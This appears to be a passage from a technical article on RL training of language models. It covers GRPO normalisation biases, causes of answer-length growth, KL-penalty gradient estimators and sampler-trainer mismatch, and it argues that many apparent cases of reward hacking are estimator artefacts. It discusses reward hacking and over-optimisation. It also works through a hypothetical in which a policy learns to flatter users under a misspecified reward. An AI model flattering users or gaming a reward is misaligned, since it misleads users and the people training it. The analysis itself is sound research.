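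$$\underbrace{\tfrac12\cdot\frac{0.01}{0.005}}_{\text{hard problems}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\cdot\frac{0.01-0.05}{0.5}}_{\text{other problems}} \approx 1 - 0.04 = +0.96$$

The update therefore makes answers shorter, even though the written reward favors longer ones. If the bonus were above 0.025, short answers would earn more, and the reward would be the cause.

*EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in GRPO training with several rewards. When all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, side rewards for things like length or format decide the advantages. Wrong answers can then get a positive advantage just for being shorter, and right answers can get a negative one for being longer. Wang and colleagues say this leads to reward hacking, and they use a plain right-or-wrong reward where possible.

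The name is understandable, because the model appears to be collecting bonuses instead of solving problems. But a short wrong answer earns only 0.01 of a possible 1.01, so the behaviour earns little written reward and is not specification gaming. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect without testing it, and they attribute it to relative advantages in general. The inflation, however, comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation, because subtracting the mean leaves the bonus at its original size.

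Reducing the bonus barely helps. If an engineer cuts it from 0.01 to 0.001, the standard deviation in the all-wrong group also shrinks tenfold, and the advantages stay at +1 and −1. Ye and colleagues prove that, apart from the effect of ε, multiplying all the rewards in a group by the same positive number leaves the normalised advantages unchanged. The behaviour will therefore hardly change until the engineer removes the bonus altogether. A simple test is to try both changes. If a tenfold cut changes almost nothing and removing the bonus changes a lot, the engineer should suspect the division by the standard deviation before redesigning the reward.

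The side reward gains influence as the model masters its training problems, which can be mistaken for a capable model discovering an exploit. With eight answers per problem, fewer than 1% of groups are all right or all wrong when the success rate is 50%, but about 66% are when it is 95%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as REINFORCE++ does, avoids most of the inflation because it uses the same divisor for every problem.

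### The case for keeping the division

The division does less harm on tasks such as mathematics, where the correct answer to a problem never changes and the reward is either 1 or 0. On these tasks, it multiplies the average update for each problem by a positive number, which changes how much the problem counts but cannot reverse the direction of its update.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out this change for large groups. Without the division, as in the variant called Dr. GRPO, training climbs the average success rate p. With it, training climbs the average of a curved function of p:

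$$f(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p} \qquad\qquad f'(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The slope f′ is the weight given to a small improvement. It is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%, so very hard and very easy problems count more than twice as much as medium ones. Researchers call this *difficulty bias*.

Extra weight on hard problems can be useful. In the simplest case, where one parameter sets the success rate p, the learning signal without the division is p(1 − p). A problem with a 5% success rate then gets about a fifth as much signal as one with a 50% success rate, compared with nearly half as much when the division is used. The division also keeps updates at a steady size when rewards have different scales, which may be why normalising within groups worked in every reward setting that *Part I* tried.

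Very easy problems get the same extra weight, which can lower average success. Suppose an update would raise one problem's success rate from 95% to 97% and lower another's from 50% to 47%. Average success falls by half a point, but f rises by 0.103 on the first problem and falls by only 0.060 on the second, so training with the division favours the update. A designer who wants the highest average accuracy therefore has a reason to drop the division, while one who cares most about rare successes on hard problems may prefer to keep it.

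Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, describe a different effect of difficulty, which arises even without the division. They look only at mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong answers, because the others produce no update under a right-or-wrong reward. On hard problems, the share of right answers in mixed groups is higher on average than the model's overall success rate. If the model succeeds 10% of the time and each group has four answers, 34% of groups are mixed, and on average 29% of their answers are right. This makes the baseline too high, and Yang and colleagues conclude that right answers to hard problems get too little credit.

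The title is stronger than the theorem. Yang and colleagues state that the baseline is unbiased over all groups. Since unanimous groups contribute nothing to the update, the average update over mixed groups is the average over all groups divided by 0.34, which has the same direction. The missing credit is also mostly harmless. In the example, a right answer in a mixed group gets an average advantage of 0.676 instead of 0.9, but multiplying by 4/3, the constant that converts GRPO's undivided advantages into RLOO's, gives 0.901.

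Yang and colleagues also prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the error they describe. Their correction tracks the model's recent success rate and uses it to give harder problems more weight. They report that it consistently improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. The improvement is evidence that extra weight on hard problems can help, but it does not show that the original estimates were biased, because the extra weight could raise scores even if those estimates were exact.

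## Why trained language models write longer answers

GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, and it also divides each answer's share of the loss (the quantity that training minimises) by the number of tokens in the answer. This second division is one of several possible reasons language models often write longer answers as reinforcement learning goes on.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero with its base model on 500 mathematics problems. The average correct answer had grown from 621 characters to 4,965, and the average wrong answer from 1,039 to 8,206. Researchers often interpret such growth as a sign that the model is learning to reason, which would not be a fault. It could also come from a reward that favours long answers, or from an update rule that lengthens answers even when length doesn't affect the reward.

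### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage A and then divides by the answer's length |o|. With an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token wrong answer gets a weight of −0.01, and each token of a 1,000-token one gets −0.001. The longer answer has ten times as many tokens, but that does not make up for the smaller weights. The slopes of the tokens' log-probabilities add up to the slope for the whole answer, so the correct update and GRPO's update are

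$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[A(o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o)\big]}_{\text{correct}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A(o)}{|o|}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o)\right]}_{\text{with the division}}$$

GRPO therefore trains the model as if a wrong answer cost 0.01 points at 100 tokens and only 0.001 at 1,000.

Suppose a model has already made a fatal mistake, and it either stops at 100 tokens or rambles on to 1,000, with equal probability. Both answers are wrong and earn the same reward, so the correct average update is zero. With the division, the push towards rambling is

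$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\,\big[-0.001-(-0.01)\big] = +0.00225$$

If the model has instead found the right answer and both versions have an advantage of +1, the sign flips and the update favours stopping. Liu and colleagues describe how the division favours short answers among the right ones and long answers among the wrong ones.

The two effects cancel if the model cannot tell while answering whether it will be right and its chance of success does not depend on length, because the advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero. The division therefore need not lengthen the average answer, but it should widen the gap in length between right and wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero does not fit this pattern well, since its wrong answers were 1.65 times as long as its right ones, compared with 1.67 times for the base model. The comparison is rough because the trained model also solves harder problems, but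 it suggests that something else caused much of the growth in length.

### Replacing the length with a constant

Liu and colleagues propose a corrected estimator, Dr. GRPO, which divides every answer's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum allowed length, and omits division by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO on the same mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward. Answers grew longer as the reward rose under both algorithms. With GRPO, they kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO.

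Swapping the estimator changed two terms at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the length division. A third arm that restored only the standard deviation term would isolate it.

The PPO formula sums the loss over an answer's tokens, but all five open-source implementations that Liu and colleagues examined, including the widely used TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, divide the loss by the answer's length, as GRPO does. This mismatch is older than GRPO, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it comes from pretraining, where programmers pack text into blocks of a fixed length and dividing by that length is harmless. An engineer who tests for length bias by replacing GRPO with PPO in one of these libraries may find no difference, because both implementations have the bias.

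### Where the extra length appears

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, tracked the lengths of right and wrong answers separately while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. With GRPO, right answers got only slightly longer, while wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer.

Samineni and colleagues also tried a simpler method that fine-tunes the model on its own answers. When the method raised the probability of right answers and lowered that of wrong ones, the wrong answers again got longer. When it used only right answers, answer length stayed roughly the same, but accuracy reached only 53.6%, compared with 71.4% for GRPO. They conclude that people mistake growing answer length for learning to reason.

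The paper's experiment links the growth in answer length to training on wrong answers, but it does not directly test the effect of dividing by length. The paper also attributes the growth to giving every token an equal share of the credit. However, the bias comes from dividing the answer's advantage by its length, not from giving every token the whole advantage, which the correct update also does.

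Averages for right and wrong answers can also rise without any answer getting longer. Suppose a test has 100 easy problems that take 200 tokens each and 100 hard ones that take 1,000. At first the model solves half the easy problems and none of the hard ones, so its wrong answers average 733 tokens. After training it solves all the easy problems and 40 hard ones. Its wrong answers now average 1,000 tokens, and the average for right answers has risen from 200 to 429. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem avoids this mistake. (Sorting of this kind cannot explain all of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's growth, because it leaves the overall average unchanged.)

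Further evidence comes from Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), who tried to shorten answers in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They used a published method that samples 16 answers to each problem and trains on only the 8 shortest, but answers became longer than without the filter. They suspect that the filter kept the model from learning from its long wrong answers. Its effect is like an extreme version of the length division, in which short wrong answers get a penalty and long ones get none. This explanation is also compatible with the Countdown result, since leaving out *all* the wrong answers removes the imbalance between short and long ones.

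### PPO on problems the model cannot solve

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue that PPO lengthens answers because of how it estimates advantages. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on four olympiad problems that it consistently failed to solve, so the reward was always −0.5. Answers grew longer during training as the loss fell.

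Every answer earned the same reward, as in the constant-reward control described earlier, so differences in reward cannot explain why the answers grew longer. Fatemi and colleagues also distinguish this growth from reward hacking.

Their explanation starts with an error in the value network. Its predictions begin near 0 and, in their set-up, a penalty on changing them keeps them from reaching −0.5. If the network predicts −0.4 just before the end, the final token brings a surprise R of −0.1. With γ at 1 and λ at 0.95, and no other surprises, the last token gets an advantage of −0.1, the one before it −0.095, and so on back through the answer. The total is about −2 for any answer longer than about 100 tokens. Averaging over an answer of T tokens gives the loss

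$$L_{\text{avg}} \propto -\frac1T\sum_{t}\hat A_t \approx -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

which is 0.02 at 100 tokens and 0.002 at 1,000. Longer wrong answers have a lower loss, and Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours them. When R is positive, the same formula favours shorter answers.

The factor 1/T again comes from dividing by answer length. Without it, the total is about −2 at both lengths and the preference in the formula disappears. The theorem therefore describes the combined effect of value errors and dividing by length, rather than a separate effect of PPO's advantage estimates.

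The plot of loss against length is also weaker evidence than it looks, because by this formula anything that lengthened wrong answers would lower the average loss, whether or not the loss caused the lengthening. The policy-gradient loss also does not measure the return, which stayed at −0.5 in this experiment while the loss fell. Repeating the run with a constant divisor, and again with the value fixed at −0.5, would show which of the two matters. With the correct value of −0.5, R is zero, so the loss would not push answers to be longer or shorter.

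Fatemi and colleagues object to Liu and colleagues' account because a longer answer has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor. Their point applies to the value of the loss but not to the update, since the correct update uses the whole sum undivided. Both teams agree on the direction of the effect in GRPO.

Setting λ to 1 spreads the surprise evenly over all tokens, and the average no longer depends on length. But errors in the value network then accumulate over the answer, and Fatemi and colleagues report slower and less stable training. They recommend keeping λ below 1, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues reached their highest reward with λ set to 1.

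Problems that the model never solves help distinguish the two algorithms. GRPO gives every answer to such a problem an advantage of zero, so dividing by length has no effect. When Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on four unsolvable problems, its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They attribute this to the KL penalty.

On problems the model could sometimes solve, answers got shorter under both algorithms as accuracy rose. The experiments used three sets of four competition problems, with average success rates of 16%, 25% and 37.5% before training. The shortening fits the paper's theory, but the reward may have contributed. The PPO runs gave −1 to any answer without a final boxed result, which penalized answers that ran out of room before reaching one.

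### When the same division shortens answers

GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) is a relative of GRPO that computes one probability ratio per answer and clips whole answers instead of single tokens. Like GRPO, it divides by answer length. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same vision-language model with GRPO and with GSPO, changing only the loss. The model's answers grew longer with GRPO and steadily shorter with GSPO.

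The proposed explanation for the difference is the balance between right and wrong answers. In GRPO, the two kinds contribute about equally to each update, so their opposite effects on length largely cancel. GSPO clips far more tokens, and its usual limits treat right and wrong answers differently. In these experiments, a wrong answer stopped contributing once its ratio had fallen by 0.2%, and a right answer once its ratio had risen by 0.25%. More wrong answers than right ones drop out, so dividing by length mostly favors shorter answers.

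Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the division. Here removing the bias made answers *longer*.

| Model | Answer length, GSPO | Answer length, LUSPO | AIME 2024 accuracy, GSPO | AIME 2024 accuracy, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens | 76.7% | 83.6% |

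An engineer who knew only the GRPO results might expect a corrected estimator to shorten answers, and could mistake this growth in length for a new fault.

Liu, Yin and colleagues call the effect in GRPO "not very significant", but they argue this from the balance between right and wrong answers and do not test a corrected GRPO. The size of the effect probably depends on the starting model. If all the answers to a prompt were equally long, the per-answer division would only rescale the update for that prompt. Nohara and colleagues found that the spread of lengths within a prompt (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 1.10 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.45 for a model that had already learned from a reasoning model's answers. With the per-answer division, the second model trained stably, but the first trained unstably and its wrong answers became much longer than its right ones.

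### Rewards that favour length

A reward can favour length directly. Chatbots often learn from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. If raters tended to choose the fuller answer, the reward model may have learned to reward length itself.

Intended-behaviour scoring can test whether the reward favours length itself. The engineer takes good, concise answers, adds sentences that contribute nothing, and scores both versions. If a concise answer scores 2.0 and its padded copy scores 2.3, the reward is misspecified. A correlation between length and score is not enough to show this, because longer answers may also contain more useful information.

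A checker that scores only the final answer gives both copies the same score, but this reward can still lengthen answers if longer reasoning is more often correct. Liu, Yin and colleagues count this as an implicit length effect of the reward and link it to the choice of training data. Under GSPO, their vision-language model's answers collapsed in length when it trained on one dataset, but grew when the training data also included mathematics problems that needed more complex reasoning. Such growth is not a flaw in the reward, because the extra length earns points by producing correct answers.

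Developers often respond to long answers by adding a length penalty. One that Nohara and colleagues tested gives an answer the reward

$$R = c - \beta\,|o|\,\max\!\left(p,\tfrac1G\right)$$

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, p is the model's success rate on the problem and G is the number of answers sampled. With β at 0.0001, an extra 1,000 tokens costs 0.05 points on a problem the model solves half the time. Fatemi and colleagues warn that a charge on every token can teach a model to stop early instead of solving the problem.

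Samineni and colleagues object that such penalties counter an effect of the training formula without correcting the formula itself. As in Nota and Thomas's counterexample, a successful change to the reward does not mean that the original reward was misspecified.

### When longer reasoning helps

The strongest evidence on whether the extra length is useful comes from experiments that largely remove the length division. Nohara and colleagues trained three small models with the loss from DAPO, a variant of GRPO that divides by the total number of tokens in the group. If fifteen answers in a group have 500 tokens each, the divisor is 7,600 when the sixteenth has 100 tokens and 8,500 when it has 1,000. The weight per token changes by about 12%, instead of the tenfold change from dividing by each answer's own length.

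Adding length penalties of different strengths produced models with different average answer lengths. In many cases accuracy rose with length, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% without a penalty, when its answers averaged over 12,000. On AIME 2025, the hardest mathematics benchmark tested, accuracy kept rising with length for two of the three models, from 27.4% to 35.6% and from 13.3% to 21.5%.

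Longer reasoning often improved the model's most common answer even when average accuracy fell. Suppose that with short reasoning, the model's answer is correct in 90% of samples on one problem and 40% on a second, where the other 60% all give the same wrong answer. Average accuracy is 65%, and the most common answer is right only on the first problem. If longer reasoning changes the rates to 65% and 60%, average accuracy falls to 62.5%, but the most common answer is right on both problems. A designer would therefore want the longer reasoning when taking a majority vote over many samples, but not when using a single sample.

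If the 4-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern on its training problems, its long answers receive less reward for correctness than shorter ones would. The excess length would then be a learning failure, even though DAPO's loss has little length bias.

Fatemi and colleagues found that much of the length of reasoning models' answers was unnecessary. Further PPO training on only eight problems that the models could sometimes solve cut average length by 54% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 40% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Both models lost 1.2 to 3.2 points of accuracy on each of the three mathematics benchmarks, although the researchers describe accuracy as preserved. Large gains on a set of science and engineering questions kept the overall average up.

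Some of the growth therefore remains when the estimator is corrected. Answers still lengthened with Dr. GRPO as the reward rose, and LUSPO produced longer and more accurate answers than GSPO. The excess growth of wrong answers under GRPO shrank more with the correction, which makes it the best-supported effect of dividing by length. The growth under PPO on unsolvable problems still needs to be tested with a constant divisor.

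### Predictions for each cause

To separate the causes, an engineer can record the lengths of right and wrong answers to the same prompts throughout training, and include some prompts that the model never solves. The predictions below assume that each cause acts alone, but real runs may combine several.

| Cause | Right answers | Wrong answers | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Measurement that separates it |
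|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO's division by answer length | Shorter | Longer | Mostly shorter, with no effect if every answer is right | Mostly longer, with no effect if every answer is wrong | Retrain with a constant divisor and change nothing else |
| PPO's value errors combined with that division | Shorter | Longer | Shorter | Longer, even if every answer is wrong | Train on never-solved prompts with identical rewards, then correct the value estimates |
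| A reward model that favours length | Longer | Longer | Longer | Longer | Score padded and unpadded copies of the same answer |
| Longer reasoning that helps | Longer where the problem needs it | Possibly longer too | Little change | Longer and more often right | Compare accuracy on new problems at several lengths, using a constant divisor |

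## KL penalties and mismatched samples mistaken for reward over-optimisation

A reward model that favours padding is one example of a wider problem with learned rewards. Training usually improves the answers at first, but later they get worse while the score keeps rising, which researchers call *over-optimisation*. The reward model is usually partly at fault, but the algorithm also affects how far the policy moves into answers that the reward model scores wrongly. A KL penalty that does not work, or samples that do not match the policy, can move the policy much further than the designer intended.

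### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a stand-in for human raters. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from the labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

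$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a' - b'd)$$

where the constants depend on the proxy. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1.

Best-of-n samples n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It never updates the policy, so estimator bias cannot explain why its gold score fell. The PPO runs behind the first formula had no KL penalty, so a faulty penalty cannot explain the drop in their gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

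An imperfect reward model does not always make the gold score fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Gao and colleagues show that if the gold scores are normally distributed and the proxy's error is independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score still rises, but more slowly than the proxy score. For the gold score to fall, the errors must be more harmful, for example by being largest in the answers that optimisation favours.

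Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same curve when rewards came from rubrics, which are checklists that a judge model uses to grade answers. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical questions, using a cheap judge for the reward, and had both that judge and a stronger one grade its answers on a separate benchmark. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

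Ignoring a random part of each checklist at every training step reduced the decline in science from 21.5 points to 16.4, so the reward contributed to the decline. All the runs used GRPO, so they do not show whether the estimator also contributed.

### Why training includes a KL penalty

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from, which usually come from the reference model or a close relative. Developers therefore add the KL penalty, with weight β:

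$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much movement a reward model's data can support. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward is at most

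$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further divergence cannot raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons extend the useful divergence by only about 2.3. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a formula of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation, though the tests used best-of-n and a related reweighting method instead of reinforcement learning.

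If the KL penalty fails, the policy can move further than the data supports. The engineer then sees the reward score rise while the answers get worse, and may pay for a better reward model without checking the penalty.

### Three estimates and their gradients

A language model has far too many possible answers for the code to sum over, so it estimates the divergence from samples. For an answer y sampled from the policy, let r = π_ref(y)/π(y). Three estimates are common:

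- the *plain* estimate, −log r
- the *squared* estimate, (log r)²/2
- the *low-variance* estimate, r − 1 − log r

Software libraries often call the plain, squared and low-variance estimates k1, k2 and k3. The plain and low-variance estimates both average exactly to the divergence, because the low-variance estimate only adds r − 1, which averages zero since r averages 1 under the policy. The squared estimate is biased, but its bias is small when the two policies are similar.

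Problems start when the code treats an estimate as a loss and differentiates it. A change in the weights alters both the estimate for each answer and how often the policy produces that answer. Automatic differentiation on answers already sampled misses the change in frequency. The gradient that the penalty needs is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[-\log r\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big]$$

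and differentiating the three estimates gives, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla(-\log r)] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla\log\pi] = 0$$

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\nabla\tfrac12(\log r)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[-\log r\,\nabla\log\pi] = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla(r-1-\log r)] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[-r\,\nabla\log\pi] = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

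The plain estimate has an expected gradient of zero because probabilities sum to one, which is also why subtracting a baseline adds no bias. In the low-variance estimate, the factor r turns an average over the policy's answers into one over the reference model's answers, so the gradient is that of the KL divergence with the two models swapped. Only the squared estimate has the right expected gradient, even though its value is biased.

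A two-action example confirms this. Suppose the reference model chooses A and B equally often, and the policy chooses A with probability sigmoid(θ) = 0.9. The derivative of log π with respect to θ is 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B, and r is 0.556 for A and 5 for B. The exact KL divergence is 0.368, and its exact gradient is 0.198.

| Estimate | Average value | Average gradient when differentiated |
|---|---|---|
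| Plain | 0.368 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0 |
| Squared | 0.285 | 0.9 × 0.059 + 0.1 × 1.449 = 0.198 |
| Low-variance | 0.368 | 0.9 × 0.044 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.400 |

The reversed divergence has an exact gradient of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which matches the last row.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that the low-variance KL estimate restrains the policy only as a side effect of its r − 1 term, which is there to reduce noise. Doubling that term would leave the average estimate unchanged but double the strength of the penalty.

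### How much of an exploit gets through

Suppose the reference model flatters the user in 1% of its answers. The reward model gives flattering answers 1 point and all others 0, although users prefer the others. Following the exact average update until it settles gives these shares of flattering answers:

| β | Plain estimate, differentiated | Squared estimate (intended penalty) | Low-variance estimate, differentiated |
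|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 36% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.6% | 90% |

The reward model is misspecified and stays the same throughout. But when β is 0.25, about a third, three quarters or all of the answers flatter the user, depending on the choice of estimate. An engineer who expected 36% and found 75% would probably conclude that the reward model was worse than it is.

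The error can also allow less flattery. When β is 0.1, the reversed divergence is the stricter penalty because it grows without limit as the policy stops producing the reference model's usual answers. When β is 10, the policy barely changes and the two divergences give nearly the same result, 1.10% and 1.11%.

The usual correct method is to subtract β times the plain estimate from the reward and then apply the policy gradient. Using the low-variance estimate there is a different mistake. The average gradient is then the intended one minus the reversed one, which in the two-action example is 0.198 − 0.400 = −0.202. This has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference model.

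When an answer has many tokens, code often computes a penalty for each token and differentiates the sum. Tang and Munos show that this gives only part of the gradient, even with the squared estimate, because an early token also affects the divergence at later ones. The full gradient weights the gradient of each token's log-probability by the sum of the log-ratios for that token and all later ones.

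### What happened in training

Tang and Munos first tested the estimates on a choice among 100 actions. When they differentiated the plain estimate, the KL divergence drifted upwards. Differentiating the low-variance estimate reduced the divergence, but when they added a reward, the policy converged to the optimum for the reversed divergence instead of the intended one.

With language models, the size of the effect depended on how far the policy was from its reference. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on mathematics problems, the low-variance and correct gradients gave similar rewards at the same divergence, probably because the policy stayed close to its reference. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence alone, the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the low-variance gradient made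 little progress.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with RLOO and several values of β. (They call the intended divergence "reverse KL", a name that Tang and Munos give to the other direction.)

| Where the estimate went | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best scores of the four |
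| Plain, differentiated in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| Low-variance, in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| Low-variance, differentiated in the loss | Reversed divergence, token by token | Stable, with lower scores |

The last row is GRPO's usual penalty. At a β of 0.05, the correct version beat it on Qwen by a relative average of 6% in mathematics and 19% in college physics, chemistry and biology. On Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues suspect that the plain estimate destabilises training when used in the loss because it adds noise without restraining the policy.

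Both teams used rewards that check the final answer rather than learned reward models. Their experiments show that the wrong gradient changes training, but the link from that change to over-optimisation rests on the mathematics. A penalty also has less to protect against when the checker is reliable. In Shah and colleagues' runs, a larger β generally lowered scores, and on a code-prediction task the run without a penalty did best.

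### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

All these gradients assume that the answers come from the policy being trained. Large training runs usually use one fast program to generate the answers and another to compute the updates. The programs load the same weights but round and add numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

Training is then off-policy from the first update. PPO's ratio usually does not show this, because it compares the trainer's new probabilities with its old ones. If the two programs differ randomly by about 1% per token, their probabilities for a 1,000-token answer typically differ by a factor of about 1.4. If the trainer's probability is 1% higher for every token, the factor is about 21,000.

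*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the mismatch behaves like a shift in a token's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A shift of 0.5 raises a probability of 0.01 to 0.0164, a ratio of 1.64, but raises 0.99 only to 0.994, a ratio of 1.004. Some of the shifts are very large in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks.

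The textbook correction weights each sample by w = π/μ, where μ is the sampler's probability and π the trainer's. This is right on average, but a few enormous weights can make training unstable. *Truncated importance weights* replace w with min(w, C) for some cap C, which introduces a bias. If g is a sample's contribution to the update,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[\min(w,C)\,g] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[g] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[\max(w-C,\,0)\,g]$$

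Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.01. The correct importance weight is 10, but a cap of 2 gives the token only a fifth of the weight it should have. If that token begins a better solution method, the model will be slow to learn the method, and an observer may think the reward discourages it.

A fixed cap also mostly affects unlikely tokens. With C at 1.5, it cuts the ratio of 1.64 above, but it never affects the token with a probability of 0.99, whose ratio cannot exceed 1.01. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* instead caps the shift in log-odds. This method is still biased, but it had the highest average over five benchmarks among the methods tested on three mixture-of-experts models. Accuracy fell when small weights were truncated too.

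Higher numerical precision reduces the rounding errors that cause part of the mismatch. Rounding a number to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can change it by about 0.4%, compared with about 0.05% for FP16, another 16-bit format. But FP16 covers a much smaller range, so very large or very small numbers can also cause errors. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites other remedies, such as making both programs send tokens to the same sub-networks.

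*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that mismatch is a failure of optimisation that develops during training and is closely tied to noisy gradients, rather than a fixed numerical flaw. Its remedy adjusts the learning rate when the average answer length surges, which the paper identifies as an early warning of collapse. This kept training stable, reduced the mismatch and reached higher peak performance than standard importance weighting. A surge in length may therefore be a sign of instability, even though it looks like a model exploiting a reward for long answers.

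The training score helps to tell a collapse from over-optimisation, because a collapse lowers the written reward too and is therefore a learning failure.

### Checking the penalty before the reward model

The engineer should first measure the divergence directly by averaging the plain estimate over complete answers freshly sampled from the current policy. This average is correct even if the code computes its gradient wrongly, so a sensible logged value does not prove that the penalty works. A better test is to raise β tenfold. If this barely changes the divergence of a policy that has moved far from its reference, the penalty is probably not working.

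Next, the engineer should log the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities for the same tokens before any update on that batch, when they ought to be identical. The largest gaps matter as well as the average, especially in mixture-of-experts models. A stricter control is a run without any mismatch, the kind of reference that *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) uses.

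The third step is to repeat the training with the plain estimate in the reward, keeping β, the reward model and the starting model fixed, and to plot a trusted measure of quality against the divergence for both runs. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on the divergence, whatever the strength of the penalty, though they warn that this may be sensitive to the training settings. If the two curves coincide but the corrected run ends at a lower divergence, the faulty penalty took the policy too far and the reward model caused the decline there. If the corrected run has higher quality at the same divergence, the old update also reduced quality in a way that the extra divergence doesn't explain.

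Only then does it make sense to judge the reward model, by comparing its scores for good answers with its scores for the answers the policy learned to write. Best-of-n sampling gives further evidence without gradient updates. If quality by a trusted measure falls as n grows, the reward model is at fault. If quality does not fall, the result is less conclusive, because the KL divergence from the original policy is only log n − (n − 1)/n. That is 5.9 nats at n = 1,000, and reaching 20 would take more than a billion samples per prompt.

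### Why a corrected penalty does not repair a bad reward

A corrected KL penalty limits how far the policy follows a bad reward, but it does not change which behaviour the reward favours. In the flattery example, flattery still rises from 1% to 36% under the correct penalty with β at 0.25. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like stopping training early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence.

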